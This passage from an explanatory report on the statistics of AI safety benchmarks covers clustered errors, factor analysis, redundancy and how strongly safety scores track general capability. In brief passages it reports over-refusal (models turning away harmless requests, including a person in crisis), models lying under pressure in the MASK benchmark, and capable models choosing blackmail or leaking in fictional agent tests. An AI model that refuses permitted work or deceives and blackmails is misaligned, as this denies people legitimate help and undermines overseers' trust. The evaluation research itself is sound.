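Here n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If the model fails two versions of the same request, both scores are below average, so the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error rises. If the responses within groups are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out.

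Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models on benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The last column of the table follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
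| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 within groups. The example's 0.3 is therefore realistic, at least for maths.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, so the five responses per prompt in Anthropic's test of Claude 2 are not independent observations. A standard error that accounts for grouping is easy to calculate, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does it from a table of item results. But the evaluator has to know which items belong together, and the formula fails when a model passes every item, because the deviations and the standard error are then all zero.

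Even weak correlations can limit how much information a benchmark provides if they run across all its questions. *Enough is enough*, an informal forum post, estimates how much responses to Omni-MATH, a maths benchmark with around 1,000 questions, still correlate once IRT has accounted for each model's overall level. The average correlation was only about 0.0008. At that level, adding questions could never give the benchmark more information than roughly 1,263 independent questions would, and the existing 1,000 are worth about 560. These figures are rough, since other methods in the post put the limit at 518 and 746, and the uncertainty in an estimate from 200 questions was almost as large as the estimate itself.

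### How factor analysis finds overlap between benchmarks

To compare whole benchmarks, an evaluator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculates the correlation between every two columns. Eight benchmarks give 28 correlations. Factor analysis then tries to explain them with a few hidden quantities called factors. It treats a model's standardised score on benchmark j as

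zⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + eⱼ

where each F is the model's level on one factor, each λ (a loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to the benchmark. If two benchmarks load 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and on nothing else, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The software looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations.

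Adding factors always improves the fit, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rules rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation between models lies along each independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.89, they are 1.89 and 0.11, so about 95% of the variation lies along one direction.

Even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance, which pushes the largest eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by comparing the eigenvalues with those from many tables of random numbers of the same size. The evaluator keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random ones at the same rank. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to 12 capability benchmarks and 96 model configurations. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold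 of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis kept one factor.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to their eight safety benchmarks, using each model's θ on a benchmark as its score. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table lists the groups from the three-factor solution, with the researchers' names for them.

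| Factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01).

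The finding that safety benchmarks measure more than one thing looks solid, but it is less certain that they measure three. When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the items, BIC, the strict criterion that also favoured the Rasch model, selected two dimensions. So did a version of parallel analysis based on principal components. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third improved them by less than half as much, and a fourth only slightly. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors are also weakly supported, because each rests on only two benchmarks.

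The group names do not reliably describe the benchmarks in them. AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests, and the researchers' own list of benchmarks puts it under refusal, but it is in the "contextual harm" group with a health benchmark. Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, is in the "truthfulness" group. All four benchmarks with language-model graders are in one group, and the two that rely on a phrase search are in another, so some of the structure may come from how graders treat different styles of reply. Regrading every response with the same grader would help to settle this.

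The analysis used the 134 of 192 models that had complete scores. Five developers account for 100 of the 192, and related models behave alike. *PhyloLM* (2024) estimated how closely models are related and used those estimates to predict about 48% of the variance in their benchmark scores, even for families left out of its training data. The 134 models therefore provide less information than 134 unrelated ones would. If they provided only as much information as 34 unrelated models, the 95% interval for the correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would be about 0.79 to 0.94, which still means heavy overlap. The correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC, 0.58, would have an interval of 0.30 to 0.77, so the third factor would be much less certain than the first.

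One check is to repeat the analysis without near-duplicate models. When Zhu kept one row per base model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, while a separate result about prediction hardly changed. Another check is to leave out one model family at a time, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* does to test its predictions.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on MATH (mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning) correlated at −0.64 among 188 well-known models but at about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard. Much of the difference came from the mix of model sizes. The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on which benchmarks are included. Adding five more refusal benchmarks to the eight would raise the 47% even if the models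 stayed the same.

A benchmark that covers many topics may still measure only a few distinct traits. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of a benchmark for calling software functions reduce to seven groups. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and found that a single dimension dominated refusals across its harm categories. In contrast, a single trait fits responses to HarmBench poorly. Evaluators therefore have to check each benchmark for redundancy rather than rely on its list of categories.

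### What happens when an evaluator averages a redundant suite

An invented suite has three benchmarks of harmful requests, one of harmless requests and one of truthfulness. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| | Careful model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark A | 85 | 98 |
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark B | 84 | 97 |
| Harmful requests refused, benchmark C | 86 | 99 |
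| Harmless requests answered | 90 | 60 |
| Truthful answers | 70 | 70 |
| **Average of the five benchmarks** | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| **Average of the three properties** | 81.7 | 76.0 |

The strict model turns away four in ten harmless requests, four times as many as the careful model, but still gets the higher average because the average counts refusal three times. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by making it refuse more of everything, as long as the share of harmless requests answered falls by less than three points for each point gained in harmful requests refused. Averaging by property puts the careful model ahead, but that isn't a neutral choice either. It gives the three properties equal weight, and a hospital and a games company might reasonably want different weights.

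When two benchmarks are negatively correlated, no weighted average represents both well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have correlation ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Equal weights reach this limit, because the sum then has variance 2 + 2ρ and covariance 1 + ρ with each score, which gives a correlation of (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ). For the correlations between the refusal benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard, the limit is between 0.34 and 0.41, so no such average is a good guide to both.

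Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard far more coherent by reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the rank correlation between the short test and the full average rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so the new average measures strictness well but safety badly. Publishing it as a safety score will reward the behaviour in the table. It is better to report the two properties separately.

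Redundancy also makes the top of a ranking unstable. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, two of the six benchmarks correlate at 0.96. Dropping one of the two moved the leading model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, a different model came first in 38% of trials. The leaderboard measures capability, but a safety ranking built by averaging scores has the same weakness.

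### Testing whether a new benchmark adds anything

The simplest test of whether a new benchmark is redundant is to predict scores on it from scores on existing benchmarks, for models that were not used to fit the predictor. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the new benchmark adds little information about how these models differ. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did this for twelve benchmarks of physical AI, a field that includes models for robots, and found that scores on some, but not all, were easy to predict from scores on the rest.

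A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the new benchmark may measure something new or its scores may be noisy. The evaluator should therefore estimate the benchmark's reliability, for example by splitting its items into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them. All versions of a template should go in the same half, because separating them would make the benchmark look more reliable than it is. A correlation of 0.82 between halves implies a reliability of 0.90 for the full benchmark, using the standard formula 2r/(1 + r). If the existing suite predicts 60% of the variance in the new benchmark's scores, about 30% of the variance is both reliable and new. If the reliability were 0.65, that share would be only 5%.

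Zhu proposes two further tests and applies them to four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, alongside eight mostly academic ones. The structural test removes the trend with release date from every score and checks whether the four new benchmarks form a factor of their own, which they did not. The predictive test hides one benchmark and predicts it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average. However, this advantage disappeared with tree-based prediction methods, and the factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did.

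If eleven benchmarks predict the twelfth better with three factors in the predictive test, the suite measures more than one thing, but the eleven also already contain more of what the twelfth measures. Zhu acknowledges that whether a benchmark adds information is a separate question, and that answering it requires either hiding the whole group of similar benchmarks at once or using an outcome from outside the suite.

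For safety, predicting an outside outcome is the better test of redundancy. The evaluator would predict the rate of harmful behaviour in real use from the existing suite, then add the new benchmark and check whether the predictions improve for models not used to fit them. A benchmark can form a distinct factor without improving these predictions. One that correlates at 0.89 with an old benchmark could still improve them a lot, since that correlation leaves 21% of the variance unshared, and that 21% might reflect a rare but severe failure.

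### When redundancy is useful

Overlap is evidence of convergent validity when the benchmarks use different methods, such as single messages, long conversations and tasks where the model controls a computer. The 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is a modest replication, because the two use different items and graders but the same basic method of sending harmful requests and grading the replies. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* argues that a highly redundant benchmark can be worth keeping to represent what several benchmarks have in common.

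Near-duplicate items are also useful if the evaluator scores them as a group. A model that refuses 19 of 20 versions of a request scores 95% on that template, but a user who tries all 20 will get an answer. To measure how well the model withstands such users, the evaluator can report the share of templates on which it refuses every version.

A private benchmark that duplicates a public one can reveal whether developers have trained on the public items. If they haven't, the two scores should move together across models. When a new model's public score jumps but its private score doesn't, the developer probably trained it on those items.

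### Why items that agree today may diverge

These correlations describe only existing models. Suppose every current model either refuses a request in both English and Swahili or answers it in both. The Swahili item looks redundant, so the evaluator drops it to save money. The next developer then improves refusals using only English training data, and the evaluator misses that the new model still answers the request in Swahili, because only the dropped item tested for this.

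In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from at most 50 items. They used 19 capability benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. When they split the models at random, drawing items at random and fitting a regression to other models' results cut the error by 37% on average, compared with averaging the scores on the same number of random items. When they fitted the methods on weaker models and tested them on the strongest, most no longer beat the simple average. The methods worked best for models whose answers resembled those of earlier models, so they are less suited to testing new models, whose answers may differ.

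Published figures can overstate how much testing a new model on part of a benchmark suite helps predict its other scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, the median error in predicting a new model's scores fell from 9.2 to 2.6 as the number of known scores rose from one to ten. But the calculation counts known scores as having zero error, so part of that drop doesn't reflect better predictions.

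Redundancy doesn't always grow as models improve. Sha and Zhao measure it with an effective number of dimensions, (Σv)²/Σv², where the v are the eigenvalues. Six unrelated benchmarks would score 6, and six identical ones would score 1. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by overall score, the effective number was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest. An evaluator who pruned the suite using results from the fairly strong models would have lost distinctions that matter among the strongest. It makes sense to keep dropped items and rerun the full suite whenever a model comes from a new developer or a new training method.

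## Separating safety from general capability

A suite of safety benchmarks that don't duplicate one another can still mostly measure general capability, if those benchmarks overlap with ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question is not answerable. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Improving a model's reasoning will therefore raise its BBQ accuracy, even if the model is as biased as before.

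### The general capability factor

Language models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others. Zhu's analysis of 12 benchmarks found a single factor underlying the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, which explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database.

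Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago and called the common factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores, and finds that it explains 90% for language models, though this figure comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Krakauer also distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes the scores. The correlations establish only the regularity, which is enough for an evaluator to check whether scores on a safety benchmark follow it.

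### How Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on the most widely used safety benchmarks of the time in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They started with 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including school maths, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They standardised each benchmark's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

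Next, they extracted the first principal component. This is the set of weights w (whose squares add up to 1) that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible between models. If zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, then

capability scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

When all the benchmarks correlate strongly, the weights are nearly equal and the score is close to a plain average. In Krakauer's analysis, the weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46. The component captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not been fine-tuned for chat.

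Finally, the researchers scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman rank correlation with the capability score. The table gives the results for chat models.

| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
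| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (harmful conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check) | GPQA | 0.78 |
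| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Altered or deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| | TAP (a language model writes the attacks) | −0.43 |
| | GCG (an algorithm optimises the attacks) | −0.28 |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge (WMDP) | Biology | −0.88 |
| | Chemistry | −0.81 |
| | Cybersecurity | −0.86 |

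The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so TruthfulQA correlates more strongly with general capability than two capability benchmarks typically do with each other. TruthfulQA also correlates at 0.83 with the computing power used in training, so the result does not depend on how the researchers built their capability score. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

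The researchers acknowledge that a low correlation with general capability is not a sign of a good benchmark. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero.

Benchmarks on the same safety topic can differ widely in how closely they track general capability, sometimes only because they use different scoring rules. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers. On the knowledge test MMLU, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. If a model says it is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For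 a model that is 95% sure and 95% right, the second term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second model appears much better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated and the second only gets more answers right.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study were of the Llama 3 generation or older, so its figures are out of date. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a later attempt by some of the same researchers to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They ask a model a factual question neutrally several times to establish what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example in a press statement. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Some of that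 negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a question cannot be scored as lying about it, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

Desai and colleagues ran the largest follow-up, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they analysed 48. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. To check this on individual items, they fitted the Rasch model to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single θ for both and once with a separate θ for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted hidden responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate θs improved predictions by 0.012, both for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark and for pairs of two capability benchmarks. By this test, the ethics benchmarks are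 no more distinct from capability benchmarks than capability benchmarks are from each other.

Separate θs improved predictions most, by 0.062, for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark. This gain may exaggerate how separate the two traits are. They are strongly inversely related, and a single θ cannot represent an inverse relationship unless one of the scores is reversed. Two benchmarks that measured the same trait, strictness, in opposite directions would therefore also show a large gain.

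*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, this time for AI agents, where the result depends on the choice of metric. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's headline metric, F1, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that models correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16. F1 is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

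### Holding capability fixed

A correlation with capability does not settle whether a safety score adds information about deployment risk. For that, an evaluator needs an outcome from real use and a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together once a third is held fixed. With S for the safety score, Y for the rate of later incidents and C for capability:

r(SY·C) = (r(SY) − r(SC) × r(CY)) / √((1 − r(SC)²)(1 − r(CY)²))

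Suppose that a safety score correlates at 0.8 with capability and at −0.45 with later incidents, so that safer-scoring models seem to have clearly fewer of them. Capability itself correlates at −0.5 with incidents. If the safety score were related to incidents only through capability, one would expect a correlation of 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.40. The actual −0.45 is only slightly stronger:

r(SY·C) = (−0.45 + 0.40) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = −0.05 / 0.52 ≈ −0.10

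Capability alone explains 25% of the variance in incidents, and adding the safety score raises this to 25.7%. Someone who already knows how capable the models are therefore learns almost nothing more about incidents from the safety score.

The estimate is fragile, however. With 40 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.40 to 0.23, so the score could be useless or fairly useful. If the raw correlation were −0.55 instead of −0.45, the partial correlation would be −0.29.

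Errors in the capability score also bias the result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis, when read as a model of common factors, assumes that individual benchmarks have no measurement error. Suppose a safety score is linked to incidents only through capability, and its raw correlation with them is −0.40. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlations shrink to 0.72 with the safety score and −0.45 with incidents, and the partial correlation is −0.13 instead of zero. The −0.10 in the example could therefore come from a safety score that adds no information about incidents beyond capability.

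Wang and colleagues used a rank version of partial correlation. They ranked the models on every measure, removed the part of each safety and outcome rank that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. Their capability measure combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With capability held fixed, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, this correlation is evidence of convergent validity. None of the outcomes came from deployment, and Wang and colleagues say that none estimates real-world harm.

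### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A safety score can reflect capability as well as safety, and it also partly reflects the format of the test. Campbell and Fiske therefore treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate their effects, a tester measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses invented data for 50 models, with reliabilities in brackets.

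| | Refusal, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Refusal, conversation | Honesty, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, multiple choice** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Honesty, multiple choice** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Refusal, conversation** | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.92) | |
| **Honesty, conversation** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.85) |

The two refusal tests correlate at 0.35 and the two honesty tests at 0.30. Campbell and Fiske first require these correlations to be clearly above zero, and with 50 models they only just are. They should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor format, which are 0.20 and 0.15. The tests meet that requirement but badly fail the third, that the same correlations exceed those between different traits tested in the same format, which are 0.70 and 0.55. A fourth requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the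 same pattern whichever methods the tester uses, can be checked only with at least three traits.

Most of the 0.70 agreement between refusing harmful requests and honesty comes from the multiple-choice format, plausibly because capable models are good at picking the intended option. An evaluator who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have concluded that models which refuse harmful requests are also honest. The evaluator could test whether capability explains the agreement by adding a capability benchmark in each format as a third trait.

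In real data, two different traits measured by the same method can correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of honesty correlated at .12 with a word-association test of honesty.

AI benchmarks rarely cover every combination of trait and format, so Desai and colleagues adapted the idea. They predicted the correlation between each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. A shared format had twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). The model rankings from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the refusal benchmarks with free replies graded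 by a language model.

### Objections and replies

More capable models may cause less of some harms. For example, a model that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer dangerous doses, so its safety score should rise with its knowledge. In the worked example, the safety score correlates with incidents at −0.45, so it is useful to a buyer with no other information. The partial correlation measures only what the score adds for someone who already knows the model's capability. It cannot show whether capability prevented the incidents, and it will make a score look useless if safety improves entirely through capability.

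This argument does not extend to every harm. Ren, Basart and colleagues note that more capable models cause fewer accidents but can do more damage when used maliciously. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks whose developers reported that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it does not verify these reports. In Wang and colleagues' data, more capable models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but chose blackmail or leaking more often in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models, and may be weaker still.

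Another objection is that a high correlation across models does not show that training on one property improves the other, because large developers may spend more on both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability governs all the scores, with a "contingent" one, where developers work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, borderline component that is high for Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at agent tasks but not exceptional at advanced maths.

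Ren, Basart and colleagues advise safety researchers to rely on scale to improve properties that correlate with capability. But if the correlation exists only because developers also work on safety, it could disappear once they stop. In their results for base models, which have no chat fine-tuning, TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70, so fine-tuning for truthfulness cannot explain all of the correlation. There is less reason to expect the correlation to persist for agents. Wang and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaking and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks, although each developer contributed few models. A direct test would be to train one model further on capability tasks alone and measure its safety before and after.

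A dangerous-capability test should correlate strongly with general capability. If scores on WMDP's biology questions did not rise with general knowledge, the questions would probably be faulty. The correlation in the table is negative only because knowing less counts as safer. The informative cases are models that know much less about weapons than their general capability would predict, for instance because the developer removed that knowledge. A strong correlation does not show whether the scores predict real harm.

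All these correlations also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more when the models span a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Suppose a safety score correlates at 0.8 with capability across models of every size, and a buyer is choosing among leading models whose capability varies only a third as much. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation among those leading models is only 0.41, just above the 0.40 cutoff below which Ren, Basart and colleagues call a correlation low. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability across all models may therefore correlate much less among the ones the buyer is considering.

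Correlations calculated from only a few models are also unstable. The correlation between MMLU and correct labelling of harmless R-Judge records was 0.85 for Wang and colleagues' first nine models and 0.16 for 20 models. TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew and later rose. However, Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and found similar results for both. An evaluator choosing between current models should calculate the correlation on models of similar capability, and should include enough of them that models from one or two developers do not determine the result.

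## Whether the items and the grading represent the risk

A safety score can be a poor guide to the harm it is named after even if it measures more than capability. Suppose a regulator worries that people will lose their savings to romance scams written with a chatbot's help. A tester turns that worry into a score in five steps, each of which leaves out part of the original harm.

The tester first defines what the evaluation should measure. "Unwillingness to help with fraud" is too vague to grade because it doesn't settle whether explaining how a scam works counts as help. The tester then lists the ways the harm can occur. The model might write the opening message, suggest whom to target, translate the replies or run fifty conversations at once from an email account. If the tester leaves out the email account, the score won't cover it. Next, the tester writes, say, 200 prompts, which are probably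 blunter than anything a real swindler would type. A grader marks each reply as safe or unsafe, so a clumsy draft counts the same as a complete script. Finally, the tester combines the results, reporting six failures as a 3% failure rate, which doesn't show whether all six came from the same trick or how much money a victim could lose.

Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, recommends defining exactly what counts as a pass and treating both harm and over-refusal as failures. A refusal rate doesn't penalize over-refusal, so a model that turns away a person in a suicidal crisis still gets full marks.

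Badly chosen items can also make a model look worse than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked about the paid subscription model of adult websites. The original study had reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. Of the ten prompts in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that a full answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline. The high success rate therefore reflects the choice of prompts at least as much as the models.

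### Two reviews of existing benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this kind of problem in language-model benchmarks of every kind, not only those for safety. A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found weaknesses in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in the tasks used to measure it and in the scoring, and concluded that these undermine the claims people base on the results. They also offer eight recommendations and a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

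*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and records which risks each one covers, how it turns results into numbers and how it connects those numbers to the real world.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Runs on a fixed set of data | 186 |
| Tests only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 |
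| Uses isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| States what it does not cover | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond known risks, 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers have anticipated but don't fully understand. Five test problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as models failing on data unlike their training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

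Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. The counts also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer runs, so they don't show that two-thirds of the testing before a typical release uses single messages.

To improve coverage, Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark list its blind spots, and that testers use automated search and seek help from outside contributors and affected communities to find failures the designers didn't think of. No list of harms will be complete, but a buyer can at least check the published blind spots against their own plans for the model.

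### Adding probability and severity

Yu and colleagues object to calling a failure rate, which is a share of test prompts, a probability of harm. They suggest multiplying the failure rate for each category by the share of real queries that fall into that category. Their example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 with the frequency of each category in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

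| Category | Test prompts refused | Share of real queries | Estimated unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The refusal rates are all above 80%, but the estimates in the last column differ by a factor of about 800. The figures Yu and colleagues print, equivalent to 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't follow from their formula, so the table has recalculated values. These put sexual content first instead of violence.

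The method assumes that real queries in a category are as hard to refuse as the test prompts. It also ignores severity, so the category with the largest number may not pose the largest risk. For example, much of the sexual content that people request from chatbots harms nobody.

Yu and colleagues weighted shortcomings by severity in a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. With the help of experts, they gave the four levels of a clinical scale weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a shortcoming at the top level counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. They then multiplied the weighted results by estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how often. For suicide attempts that led to injury, the "potential-harm burden" of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5.

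Most of that gap comes from how many people use the two products. Both models gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimate assumes 46,200 such interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing burden by interactions gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses the order. The total helps a public health agency decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per interaction. Both figures also depend on the grader, a language model that gave exactly the same grade as an expert 77% of the time in a check of only 30 replies.

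The same approach can estimate the financial cost of failures. For copyrighted text, Yu and colleagues multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to get round safeguards (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result, about $14,000 a year, is probably too high, since most attempts to get round safeguards aren't aimed at copyrighted text. But a much larger platform or much higher damages would raise it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This method can only give an order of magnitude, but the tester has to write down every assumption between the score and the harm.

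Yu and colleagues also want to add a safety margin to benchmark results, as in engineering, and to treat the failure rate as a lower bound on deployment risk. The margin is sensible, but the failure rate may not be a lower bound, because a benchmark full of expert attacks can overestimate the risk.

### Long conversations and tools

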